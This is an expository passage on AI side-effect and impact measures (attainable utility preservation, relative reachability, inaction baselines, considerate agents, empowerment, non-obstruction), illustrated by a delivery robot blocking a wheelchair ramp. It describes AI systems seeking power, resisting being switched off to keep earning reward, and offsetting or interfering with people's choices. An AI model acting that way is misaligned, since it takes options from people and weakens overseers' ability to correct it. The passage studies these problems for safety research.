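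A penalty on change in the world would also fail to measure Mira's loss, because it would count only the difference in where the robot stands. The best-option rule would miss the loss too, even with Mira as the chooser, because her best option that day is still available. Kreps's measure does reflect the loss. Applied to Mira, with one possible taste for each place, it falls from 5 to 1.

In two variations the robot starts inside the building, and Mira again stays at home:

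| Event | Change in Mira's outcome | Robot's loss | Mira's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot goes idle on the ramp | 0 | 0 | 4/5 |
| The robot's load breaks the ramp | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| The robot's motor burns out in an unused storeroom, and a spare robot takes over | 0 | 4/5 | 0 |

When the ramp breaks, the robot's loss tracks Mira's because both need a ramp. A robot with legs could climb over the rubble and would lose nothing, while Mira's loss would still be 4/5. The agent's options are a good stand-in for a person's only as far as the two share conversion factors. Software agents often share very few with the people they affect. For example, an agent with administrator rights can lock a user out of an account and keep all of its own access.

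The burnt-out motor is an example of the opposite error. The penalty would lead the robot to protect its motor as carefully as the only ramp, even though the owner can replace the motor and nobody else is affected.

### Reasons for measuring the agent

Daniel Filan raised this problem with Turner on AXRP, Filan's podcast on AI safety research. When a robot breaks a vase, Filan said, the trouble seems to be that he can no longer put it on his table, not that the robot can't. Turner agreed that convenience was a large part of why the penalty measures the robot's abilities instead of the person's. The designer already knows which actions the robot can take, but specifying what a person can do is hard.

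Turner also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do what they really want, they can get at least that much by having the robot do it. If their true goal was worth 10 to them before the robot acted, and the robot can still achieve 9 of it, they lose at most 1. This assumes that what the robot can achieve is worth the same to people as what they could achieve themselves. Turner acknowledged that this isn't always true, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person.

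Filan suggested that preserving the agent's abilities comes close to preserving one's own as long as one controls the agent, and Turner agreed that AUP implicitly depends on some such control. If Mira had a button that sent the robot away, for example, its ability to clear the ramp would in effect be hers, and she could reach all five places again. But the delivery robot is controlled by its designers and operator, so preserving its abilities protects Mira only once they know about the ramp, and only if they would act on her behalf.

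The other defence is that attainable values tend to rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues give everyday examples, such as someone who goes hiking and then can't get to the airport as quickly. Their gridworld experiment, in which five random rewards were enough, concerns only one agent's ability to pursue different goals. The agent can stand in for other people only if its abilities rise and fall with theirs, which the experiment did not test.

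The gridworld with the pacing person is weak evidence for that claim, even though the agent learned not to bump into him. Contact removed the person from the grid, so the agent could no longer reach any state that included him. The agent probably avoided him for the same reason it avoided pushing a crate into a corner. Avoiding a person for that reason is better than running into him, but it doesn't protect someone whose options the agent can take away without affecting its own.

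Turner's own account of impact is a reason to measure Mira's options instead. He holds that impact happens to agents, not to the state of the world, and that objects and access to places matter because of what they mean to someone. Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but it would not matter to us. Losing your keys or being locked in a room barely changes the world, but either can feel like a big deal because you can no longer do what you wanted. If Turner is right, the impact in the ramp case falls on Mira, and a calculation from the robot's position misses it.

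This account differs slightly from Sen's. It measures impact by a person's actual aims, so there was no impact if Mira was certain to want to stay at home for as long as the robot blocked the ramp. Sen would still see some loss. The two accounts will rarely differ in practice, because few people can be certain that they won't need to go to the pharmacy.

*Be Considerate*, by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, criticises relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method for considering only the agent's own future abilities. Other agents have different abilities, and an effect that is good for one may be bad for another. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. This doesn't reduce the agent's own options, but the others have to wait for the tool.

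Heitzig and Potham, who share this objection, also allow for people's mistakes. Relative reachability and AUP assume that the chooser follows the best possible policy. This assumption is reasonable for a planning agent, but if it were applied to Mira, a way out of the building would count as open even if she was very unlikely to find it.

These criticisms seem right for any agent that shares a space with people who don't control it. The stand-in is easier to defend for a household robot whose owner can redirect it and uses the same objects.

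### When an agent gains options

Sen's claim that choosing is itself a valuable part of living doesn't apply to a delivery robot, unless the robot has a welfare of its own. Without that, giving the robot a choice of nine routes doesn't in itself improve anyone's life. The robot's options matter because of what it might do with them, which can help or harm people.

Turner said on AXRP that with very powerful systems he would worry less about broken vases than about an AI taking power from people. He defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is close to having a large option set. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, he and his co-authors ask when the best policy for a goal will involve gaining or keeping power. Roughly, when an agent must choose between two separate groups of outcomes, most goals favour the larger group. For example, if one path leads to one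 outcome and another leads to four, and each outcome has a random value, the best outcome lies on the second path for four goals out of five.

Turner also gives an exception, in which someone who can teleport anywhere except one place has no reason to spend time upgrading the teleporter unless they want to go there. Still, a machine will often have a reason to keep its options open whether its goal is right or mistaken, so an increase in its options is no sign that it is serving anyone well.

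*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses what happens when an agent maximises an imperfect proxy for what people want. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently able agent will cause a catastrophe, and it would have done better to ignore the proxy. But if the agent's abilities are limited enough, the same kind of proxy can lead to better results than people get today. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". On this analysis, making an agent more able may be harmful even if its objective stays the same.

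People's gains can also harm others, as Parikh shows with an example of a car sale. Sona bought a car for $500 and offers it for $600 to Ravi, who values it at $900. The sale would leave her $100 better off and him $300 better off. Then Ravi acquires a gun. He can still do everything he could do before, but he can now also threaten Sona into giving him the car. He would gain $900 and she would lose $500. Parikh's remedy is a legal punishment severe enough to make the threat worth less than $300 to Ravi.

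That remedy targets one use of Ravi's options and leaves the rest alone. This suits a person, because his other options are valuable to him and that value has to be weighed against the danger to Sona. A robot's options have no such value to the robot, so denying it them loses only the useful work it could have done with them. A designer who can't predict what the robot would do therefore has much less reason to allow it those options.

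Because AUP takes an absolute value, a single number covers both the agent's losses, which stand in for people's losses, and its gains, which are treated as a danger. AUP might therefore penalize a robot that repairs a bridge as much as one that gives itself a key to every building in town, although only the repair gives other people more options.

Measuring people's options separately would distinguish the bridge from the key, but some cases would remain difficult. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. This expands people's options, but expands the robot's more. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people also gain. Turner considered penalising an agent for greatly increasing its ability to achieve its main goal, but not for achieving it. He told Filan he was inclined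 to doubt there was a clean way to do this for an agent that maximises utility.

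## The comparison point, and options that are used up by choosing

A penalty on lost options, whether the robot's or Mira's, compares the options someone has now with those they have in the baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, treat the choice of baseline as a separate problem from the choice of measure. Most published penalties use one of three:

- The starting state is the situation in which the agent began.
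- Inaction throughout is the situation that would exist by now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- Inaction at the last step is the situation that would exist if the agent had behaved as it did until its latest action, and had then done nothing for one step.

### The diner and the vase

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds to show how a baseline can go wrong. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square further after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the dish on the way.

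A simplified version has three states: the dish is on the belt, set aside, or eaten. Suppose the agent can move the dish on and off the belt until somebody eats it. The agent can reach all three states before the dish is eaten, but only the eaten state afterwards. With undiscounted relative reachability, the starting-state baseline gives a penalty of 2/3 once the diner has eaten, and no penalty if the agent takes the dish away. The agent therefore has a reason to take the diner's food, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. Both inaction baselines remove this reason, because the diner would also have eaten if the agent had done nothing.

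But they do not always protect the diner. If the agent takes the dish for some other reason, it can reach more states than in the baseline, so a penalty that counts only losses is still zero.

In the second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The starting state works well as the baseline here because the vase was whole at the start. If the baseline is inaction throughout, it soon contains a broken vase, and a penalty on absolute change applies at every step while the real vase stays whole. In a three-state version like the one above, the penalty is 2/3 per step, or 10 over 15 steps, before weighting. The agent can avoid most of this by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Using inaction at the last step as the baseline removes this incentive. Once the vase is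 off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once.

That baseline has a weakness of its own, which is that it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole after that step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare inaction rollouts, which are imagined futures in which the agent does nothing further. Full AUP makes this comparison at a single later step. Theirs covers every later step, by giving each source of value x a rollout value:

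RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ Vₓ(sₖ), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing from s. Let x be having the vase safely off the belt, which is attainable (V = 1) until the vase breaks and unattainable (V = 0) afterwards. If γ is 0.9 and the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If the agent leaves the vase alone, the value is 1. The penalty for x is therefore based on a loss of 0.81, whereas a direct comparison would give a loss of 0.

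### Which combinations passed

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of baseline and measure, using a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing:

| Measure | Sushi, starting state | Sushi, either inaction baseline | Vase, starting state | Vase, inaction throughout | Vase, inaction at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
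| Unreachability, undiscounted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, absolute change | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, losses only | Fails | Passes | Passes | Mixed | Passes |
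| AUP, absolute change | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Unreachability passes Sushi with the starting-state baseline because its penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does, which is also why it failed in Box. The undiscounted, losses-only version of relative reachability passes Vase with inaction throughout as the baseline because the agent could still break the rescued vase, so it has lost no reachable states. With discounting, the broken state takes longer to reach than in a world where the vase is already broken, and this small loss is enough to cause offsetting.

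An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, out of a possible 1. These two gridworlds therefore mostly test whether the penalty causes bad behaviour.

### Options that people use up

The diner who eats the sushi can no longer choose to leave it, but has not been deprived of anything, because both options were available. Sen's capability set describes the options a person has before they choose, and London and Heidari's model also assesses options at that point. Choosing one of them doesn't shrink the set that existed before the choice, although it does reduce the options that remain afterwards.

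Ana's day shows that counting a person's remaining options can be misleading. In the morning, four combinations of working and eating are open to her. After she has eaten, only the two that include a meal remain, and once she has cycled to work, only one does. She has lost 3/4 of her morning options, even though she did everything she wanted. If the council had closed the cycle path that morning, she would have lost only the combination of working and eating, or 1/4. An agent that tried to preserve her morning options would therefore do better by hiding her lunch than by keeping the path open.

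A baseline of inaction throughout avoids this as long as Ana would have made the same choices without the agent. It fails when the agent takes part in the choice. If she buys her meal from a vending robot, then in the baseline she still has her ten euros and all four combinations. The measure penalises the robot for removing two of them, even though she chose to buy the meal.

The agent may also be unable to tell what people would have done. In the appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and it should avoid breaking the vase on the other nine. To do this, it must compare the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average, and they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

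Turner points out that each baseline reflects an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Using the starting state assumes that someone has already arranged the world well. Using inaction throughout assumes that processes already under way will do so. Using inaction at the last step assumes that people keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does. This last baseline leaves the most room for people's choices because it includes whatever Ana has chosen so far, but unfortunately it also includes whatever the agent has done so far.

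A comparison closer to Sen's would keep the moment of assessment fixed. It would list everything Ana could have done from the morning onwards if the agent behaved one way, and compare this with the list if the agent behaved another way. Eating lunch changes neither list, and neither does the vending robot's sale, since she could have declined it. Closing the path removes a combination from one of the lists. None of the three baselines works like this, because each is compared with a current state that Ana's choices have already altered. The result still depends on when the comparison starts. If she spends her savings today, tomorrow's list will be shorter, and a designer who starts a new comparison each morning will count that as a loss.

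### Effects that the agent should undo

Offsetting is sometimes what people want. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the comparison point is inaction at the last step, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. If the comparison point is inaction throughout, the outcome is compared with one in which the door was never opened, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

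Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives a more serious case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car accelerates towards its destination and will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. The impact measure penalises the predicted collision when the car accelerates. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so the penalty may even discourage braking.

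Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. The open door is a means of getting to the shop, whereas the intact vase is the purpose of the rescue. Vika suggests using inaction throughout as the comparison point and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also make it ignore the side effects of those states. Some tasks have no distinct point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, which the agent should leave alone, while allowing it to undo other effects. They leave open how to do this for tasks without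 a goal state.

Offsetting becomes more dangerous as time passes. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. If a robot built a footbridge ten years ago, families may since have chosen homes and schools assuming it would stay. Removing it would bring the landscape closer to the baseline but take away options those families rely on.

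### Future tasks

The future-task approach, from the 2020 paper, rewards the agent for remaining able to do whatever someone may ask of it next. The next task starts from wherever the current one ends, and Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal. In a world without chance, the extra reward in a given state is:

β × D × Σ over i of F(i) × γ^Nᵢ

Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach goal i, F(i) is the probability of that goal, and β is a weight. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then.

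This version encourages the agent to interfere, because an agent that saves the sushi can still do future tasks that involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. Both agents then pursue goal i, and the real agent gets the reward only when both have reached it. Nᵢ becomes max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′), where Nᵢ′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs.

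Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent could put flowers in the vase in three steps. That goal is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 to an agent that can do it in either three steps or one, and nothing to an agent that has broken the vase. If the goal is instead to put the sushi in the fridge, and the diner would have eaten it by default, the reference agent can never succeed, so the goal is worth nothing even to an agent that has saved the sushi.

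Krakovna and colleagues say there is an incentive to interfere if, when the task itself gives no reward, some policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does. No such policy exists in a deterministic environment. Since max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′) is never smaller than Nᵢ′, an agent can earn at most γ^Nᵢ′ for a goal, and an agent that follows the baseline policy earns exactly that. The resulting incentives match those of relative reachability with inaction throughout, so the main advance is in the derivation and the proof.

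They tested the approach in Sushi, in a gridworld with a vase in the agent's path, in Box, and in two puzzles where an agent collecting coins can push boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The figures are average numbers of interferences or side effects per episode:

| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase in path | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
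| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with reference agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reference agent almost eliminates interference in both versions. With three boxes, which only the neural network version could handle, the agent still caused about a third as many side effects as one with no extra reward. Krakovna and colleagues set the weight, β, more realistically than in the 2018 experiments. They used the largest β that still let the agent earn full reward on its task, or at least 90% of it with the neural network. A designer can do this without a hidden score for good behaviour.

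### When the agent lets options lapse

All this work assumes that what happens without the agent is an acceptable standard. We can test this assumption by applying relative reachability to the five places Mira could go. In the third case below, a neighbour used to lay a portable ramp for her every morning. A robot took over, and the neighbour accepted a job with early hours that she would otherwise have refused. In the fourth case, Mira could not leave home until the robot built a permanent ramp.

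| Event | Starting state | Inaction throughout | Inaction at the last step | Is Mira deprived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira cancels her library membership | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A storm wrecks the ramp, and a robot that could repair it does nothing | 4/5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The robot stops laying the portable ramp | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 | Yes |
| The robot removes the permanent ramp it built | 0 | 0 | 4/5 | Yes |

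No baseline matches the last column. The inaction baselines correctly ignore Mira's own choice, but they also ignore the storm, because the robot caused neither. Sen's approach treats the loss from the storm as a deprivation whatever its cause, as it does when someone goes hungry because there is no work. With inaction at the last step as the baseline, the agent is never penalised for doing nothing, so it can abandon someone who has come to depend on it. Inaction throughout counts the lost help in the third case, but only because the neighbour would otherwise have kept helping. If Mira had never had other help, that penalty would be zero too.

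The best defence of using inaction as the baseline is that agents are responsible for what they do. In a comment on her post, Vika argues that if a system is never deployed and someone dies, the death is not the system's responsibility or part of its impact. The baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not what ought to happen.

Many moral philosophers similarly distinguish doing harm from allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Warren Quinn's view that people have a stronger right against others doing them harm than against others allowing it, so doing harm requires a much stronger justification. Samuel Scheffler argues that people can't hold one another responsible without giving special importance to what each of them does. James Rachels disagrees with the distinction. He compares a man who drowns his young cousin in the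 bath with one who plans to, but finds the boy already drowning and watches. Rachels thinks the second man is just as bad, though an impact measure with an inaction baseline would not penalize him.

Scheffler's argument is about people who can be held to account, and it is unclear whether it extends to a robot, but a practical argument does. A robot penalised for every loss of options would have a reason to intervene whenever anyone's options narrowed, and it would often mistake a choice for a deprivation, as with the sushi. An inaction baseline gives it no such reason. However, the penalty then gives the robot no reason to repair Mira's ramp either, so any such reason has to come from its task. Quinn's view suggests a compromise in which losses the agent allows are penalised less heavily than those it causes. But any penalty for allowed losses brings back some of the incentive to interfere.

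Comparison with inaction is also an imperfect test of what an agent has done. The encyclopedia describes an example by Frances Howard-Snyder in which an SS officer tortures someone to death, and a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home. The officer clearly killed the victim, even though the victim would have died anyway. Similarly, if one robot wrecks Mira's ramp and a second would have wrecked it otherwise, a measure that compares the outcome with inaction throughout gives the first robot a penalty of zero.

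Withdrawing help is hard to classify as doing or allowing harm, even without a baseline. McMahan (1993) proposes in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* that withdrawing aid counts as killing if the aid was complete and self-sustaining, and as letting die if it needed further contributions from the person providing it. By analogy, removing the permanent ramp would be doing harm, and no longer laying the portable one would be allowing it. A baseline of inaction at the last step separates the two cases in the same way, although Mira can't leave home in either.

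### Defaults other than inaction

Doing nothing is itself dangerous in some tasks, such as driving on a motorway, where Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction probably means a crash. If the agent's actions are compared with that crash, it isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, as Krakovna and colleagues note in a similar example about a winding road. Rollouts have a related problem because they assume the agent does nothing after it acts, so an agent that jumps can't prepare to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest assuming that it continues with its current policy.

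They also point out that in a chaotic world, almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction, which makes it even harder to find a weight that allows useful actions but not dangerous ones. It might help to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, but they knew of no penalty that did this.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) offers a more flexible comparison point, measuring harm against a default action that need not be inaction. In the paper's example, half of all untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because it kills them when they would have recovered without it.

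The same definition can count a failure to help as harm. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who does nothing causes no harm. If the default is treatment 1, the same doctor harms 30% of patients, because survival falls from 80% to 50% and nobody gains. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) similarly uses a default level of utility to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about what that default should be.

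Later work has not settled on a better baseline. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise a policy for the share of people it leaves worse off than a reference action would, but the designer has to supply that action or a policy that chooses it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes inaction as the usual baseline in research on side effects. It also mentions Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent's performance with that of an agent that always leaves the decision to a human.

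A designer could make laying the ramp each morning the robot's default, so that stopping would carry a penalty of 4/5. But someone would first have to decide that Mira is entitled to rely on the robot.

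## Measures computed on other people's options

Even a well-chosen default protects Mira only if the penalty measures her options rather than the robot's. Since 2020, several researchers have proposed measures of what other people can attain. Some only discourage an agent from leaving people with less than they had, while others also reward it for giving them more. That reward gives the agent a reason to act on its beliefs about people's options, even if those beliefs are wrong.

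### Other people's value functions

The simplest change to a penalty is to replace the agent's value functions with other people's. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do this for an agent that finishes its task before anyone else acts, as a household robot might while the residents are out. On the step that ends the task, the agent receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

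bonus = γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′), summed over a list of value functions V

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves the world in, each V is a value function that someone who acts later might have, and P(V) is the probability of that value function. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much the agent gives up for others. Ten value functions can represent ten residents, or ten guesses about what a single resident values.

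If the list includes wishes Mira might have had as well as her actual wish, the bonus falls when the robot blocks her ramp, even on a day when she stays home. The sum is then Kreps's measure with Arrow's probabilities, applied to her, except that V is the value she can expect from how she will actually behave rather than from the best possible plan.

This bonus rewards both helping and avoiding harm. A second version removes the reward for helping by replacing V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. If a resident's value was 10 at the start, leaving them at 7 reduces the bonus, but leaving them at 15 earns no more than leaving them at 10. The formula takes the minimum separately for each value function, so a gain for one resident can't cancel a loss for another. A third version uses only the lowest value on the list, to guard against rare disasters.

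In an example that shows how the versions differ, several agents will enter a grid from different sides and want to play with a doll. With the version that averages over the other agents, the first agent leaves the doll closer to most of them. With the worst-case version, it leaves the doll closer to whoever is furthest away. With the version that counts only falls below the starting value, the agent doesn't move the doll, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

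The main experiments use Craft-World, a gridworld inspired by the game Minecraft. Two agents each have to build a box, for which they need wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. In one experiment they act at the same time, and the second agent follows a fixed script:

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
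| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key reduces the first agent's reward by 1 and spares the second a loss of 90, so even a small coefficient, anything above 1/90, makes it worthwhile. In another experiment, where the agents act one after the other, a high coefficient led the first agent to give up 12 in reward to carry extra wood to the factory, although the second would have lost no more than that by fetching it. The total reward was highest at a middle value of the coefficient.

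The agent needs a list of other people's value functions, and the researchers don't say how to obtain a realistic one. In the experiments where agents acted one after another, they trained the later agents beforehand on known rewards. For real people they suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and they acknowledge that an agent with a mistaken list could reduce people's well-being while appearing to sustain it. Different people's values may also be on different scales, as Ana's tastes were. If the expected bonus is negative, the agent may avoid it by never finishing. The researchers prove that this doesn't happen when there is no discounting, every step carries a penalty, and at least one of the agent's policies is certain to finish.

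### Skills that others can still use

A version in the paper's appendix needs less information. It replaces the value functions with a list of skills, each described by the states in which someone could start using it. The bonus is α₂ times the probability that someone can start the next skill they try to use. If the list contains only skills that people could use at the beginning, the agent gains nothing by creating new ones.

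In the test, five other agents may later want to collect a parcel from a locked mail room, and the agent with the key must decide where to leave it. With a coefficient of 1, it leaves the key in the nearest room, which only two of the five can enter. With a coefficient of 5, it chooses a room that four of them can enter, and with 25 it walks to the common area, which all five can enter. Making the key available to two more agents is worth 0.4 of a step at the lowest coefficient and 10 steps at the highest, so whether the fifth agent can collect a parcel depends on how far the agent with the key has to walk.

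In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) present both versions as a way for an AI system to serve people whose values differ. In their example, a robot chef in a shared student kitchen should clean up, leave some milk for others and keep ingredients apart for people with allergies. The paper uses the list of skills to represent people's agency, meaning what they can set about doing.

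Of these versions, the list of skills is closest to a capability set because it records what someone could do, whatever they end up doing. But like AUP, it misses combinations unless the designer lists them, so it would not show that Ben can't afford both a meal and the bus.

### Counting the states another agent can reach

All these versions require someone to list what people might want or do. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) ask whether an agent can instead help another agent, which they call the leader, by watching how it moves. Their argument relies on the result that most goals favour the larger of two groups of outcomes. Turner treats this result as a reason to worry about an AI system that gains options, while Franzmeyer and colleagues treat it as a reason to give options to someone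 else, since a leader who can reach more states is probably better placed whatever its goal is.

They define three measures of a leader's choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader might be after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's position after n steps, −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′), where p(s′) is the probability of being in state s′.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

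All three measures use the leader's actual policy, so the two entropy measures can be low for someone who has many options but strongly prefers one. If Mira is equally likely to visit any of four places, her entropic choice is 2 bits. If she goes to the café 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, it is about 0.24 bits, although she could still go to all four. A helper could raise it by making the café worse, so that she visited the four places more evenly.

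The researchers tested the first two measures in a small gridworld. In one scenario, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch, and the leader wants an apple on the other side. In another, the apple lies at the end of a narrow dead end, which the helper can block. The leader either gets the apple or doesn't:

| Helper's objective | Door | Dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's choice, long look-ahead and high discount factor | Opens it | Stays out of the way |
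| Leader's choice, short look-ahead and low discount factor | No coordinated behaviour | Not singled out as a failure |
| Leader's choice, short look-ahead and high discount factor | Depends on the settings | Blocks the entrance |
| Leader's own reward | Opens it | Stays out of the way |

The helper blocks the dead end as a direct result of the measure. A corridor offers few moves, so keeping the leader out increases the leader's measured choice, even though the corridor contains the only thing the leader wants. Looking 12 steps ahead prevents this because 12 steps are enough to cover the whole grid. No practical look-ahead would cover a whole city, so a helper there might steer someone away from a narrow lane that leads to a clinic.

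The approach did well in larger tests. In a foraging game where two agents must stand beside an apple together to collect it, a helper trained only on the leader's immediate choice helped the leader earn about as much reward as a helper trained on the leader's own reward did. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the measure gives feedback at every step, while the reward changes only when someone catches the leader. In a third test, a helper distributed three kinds of goods to two consumers whose tastes it didn't know. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper acted at random, 8% when it was trained on their rewards, and between 7% and 8% when it was trained on their choice.

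These results show that a helper can use a count of options in place of unknown goals when pursuing those goals requires room to move or a variety of goods. They are weaker evidence that a helper can learn the measure by observation, because in the foraging and tag games the researchers computed it directly from the leader's policy.

### Empowerment

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their helper with one that maximised an approximation of the leader's empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the channel capacity between a chooser's actions and the states that follow:

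empowerment = max over p(a) of I(a; s′)

I(a; s′) is the mutual information, the number of bits someone would learn about the next state s′ from being told the action a. The maximum is over all the probabilities the chooser could give to the actions. Empowerment is log₂ k if k actions lead with certainty to k different states, and 0 if the next state doesn't depend on the action. A bus that drops its passengers at random stops would raise Mira's entropic choice but not her empowerment, because her actions wouldn't affect where it dropped her.

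In the two gridworld scenarios, the empowerment helper opened the door only with a look-ahead of 2 to 5 steps and stayed out of the dead end only with a look-ahead of 1 or 2, so only a look-ahead of 2 steps worked in both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the failures came from the approximation, which partly counted the helper's own empowerment.

A more basic problem is that channel capacity does not depend on anyone's goals, and a better approximation would not change that. A person choosing among four doors has 2 bits whether the doors lead to four different broom cupboards or to a home, a pharmacy, a library and a café. Someone who can leave a sheet of paper in any of a thousand positions on a desk has nearly 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham reject the measure for this reason and because it assumes that people never choose the wrong action.

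### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed a condition in 2020 that brings goals back in. He calls an AI system non-obstructive with respect to a set S of goals if switching it on makes none of them harder for people to achieve:

V(P, AI on) ≥ V(P, AI off) for every goal P in S

V(P, …) is how well goal P turns out when people act as they would if P were their goal. This condition doesn't reward expansions, and it doesn't let gains for one goal make up for losses to another. The delivery robot on the ramp would violate the condition for every goal that requires Mira to go out, however many parcels the robot delivered.

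The condition also explains why it matters that people can correct an AI. If people who want P can switch the AI off, they will do so when it starts to get in the way of P, so V(P, AI on) can't fall far below V(P, AI off). This holds for many different goals, and the AI doesn't have to know which of them people have. Turner presents this as a reason to want AI systems that accept correction.

The definition relies heavily on its assumption about what people would do if they had a given goal. Nobody has a function that predicts this for arbitrary goals, and a machine that used a poor one could satisfy the condition formally while obstructing people in practice. The set S is also a problem, because goals outside it aren't protected and it can't include every goal. For example, no system can satisfy the condition for the goal that nobody ever switches it on. Turner's proposal is a test for judging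 designs and doesn't include a way to train an agent that passes it.

### Power in bits

Of these proposals, Heitzig and Potham's has the most complete formula and is the only one inspired by Sen's capability approach. They represent a goal as a set of states in which a person would have what they want. For person h and goal g, the attainment C is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise, it is a discount factor γₕ times the expected value of C after the next step. A goal the person is certain to reach in three steps has attainment γₕ³. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes.

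The person's power combines the attainments of all the goals they might have:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

The reliability parameter ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms:

1. Neutrality: power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are.
2. Monotonicity: power changes continuously and rises whenever any goal becomes more attainable.
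3. Independence: a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives more power.
4. Unreachable goals: adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing.
5. Reliability: moving attainment from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
6. Delay: discounting every goal by the same factor doesn't reverse any ranking.
7. Additivity: if a person's life divides into two parts that don't affect each other, and goals are combinations of one goal from each part, the power in each part adds up.

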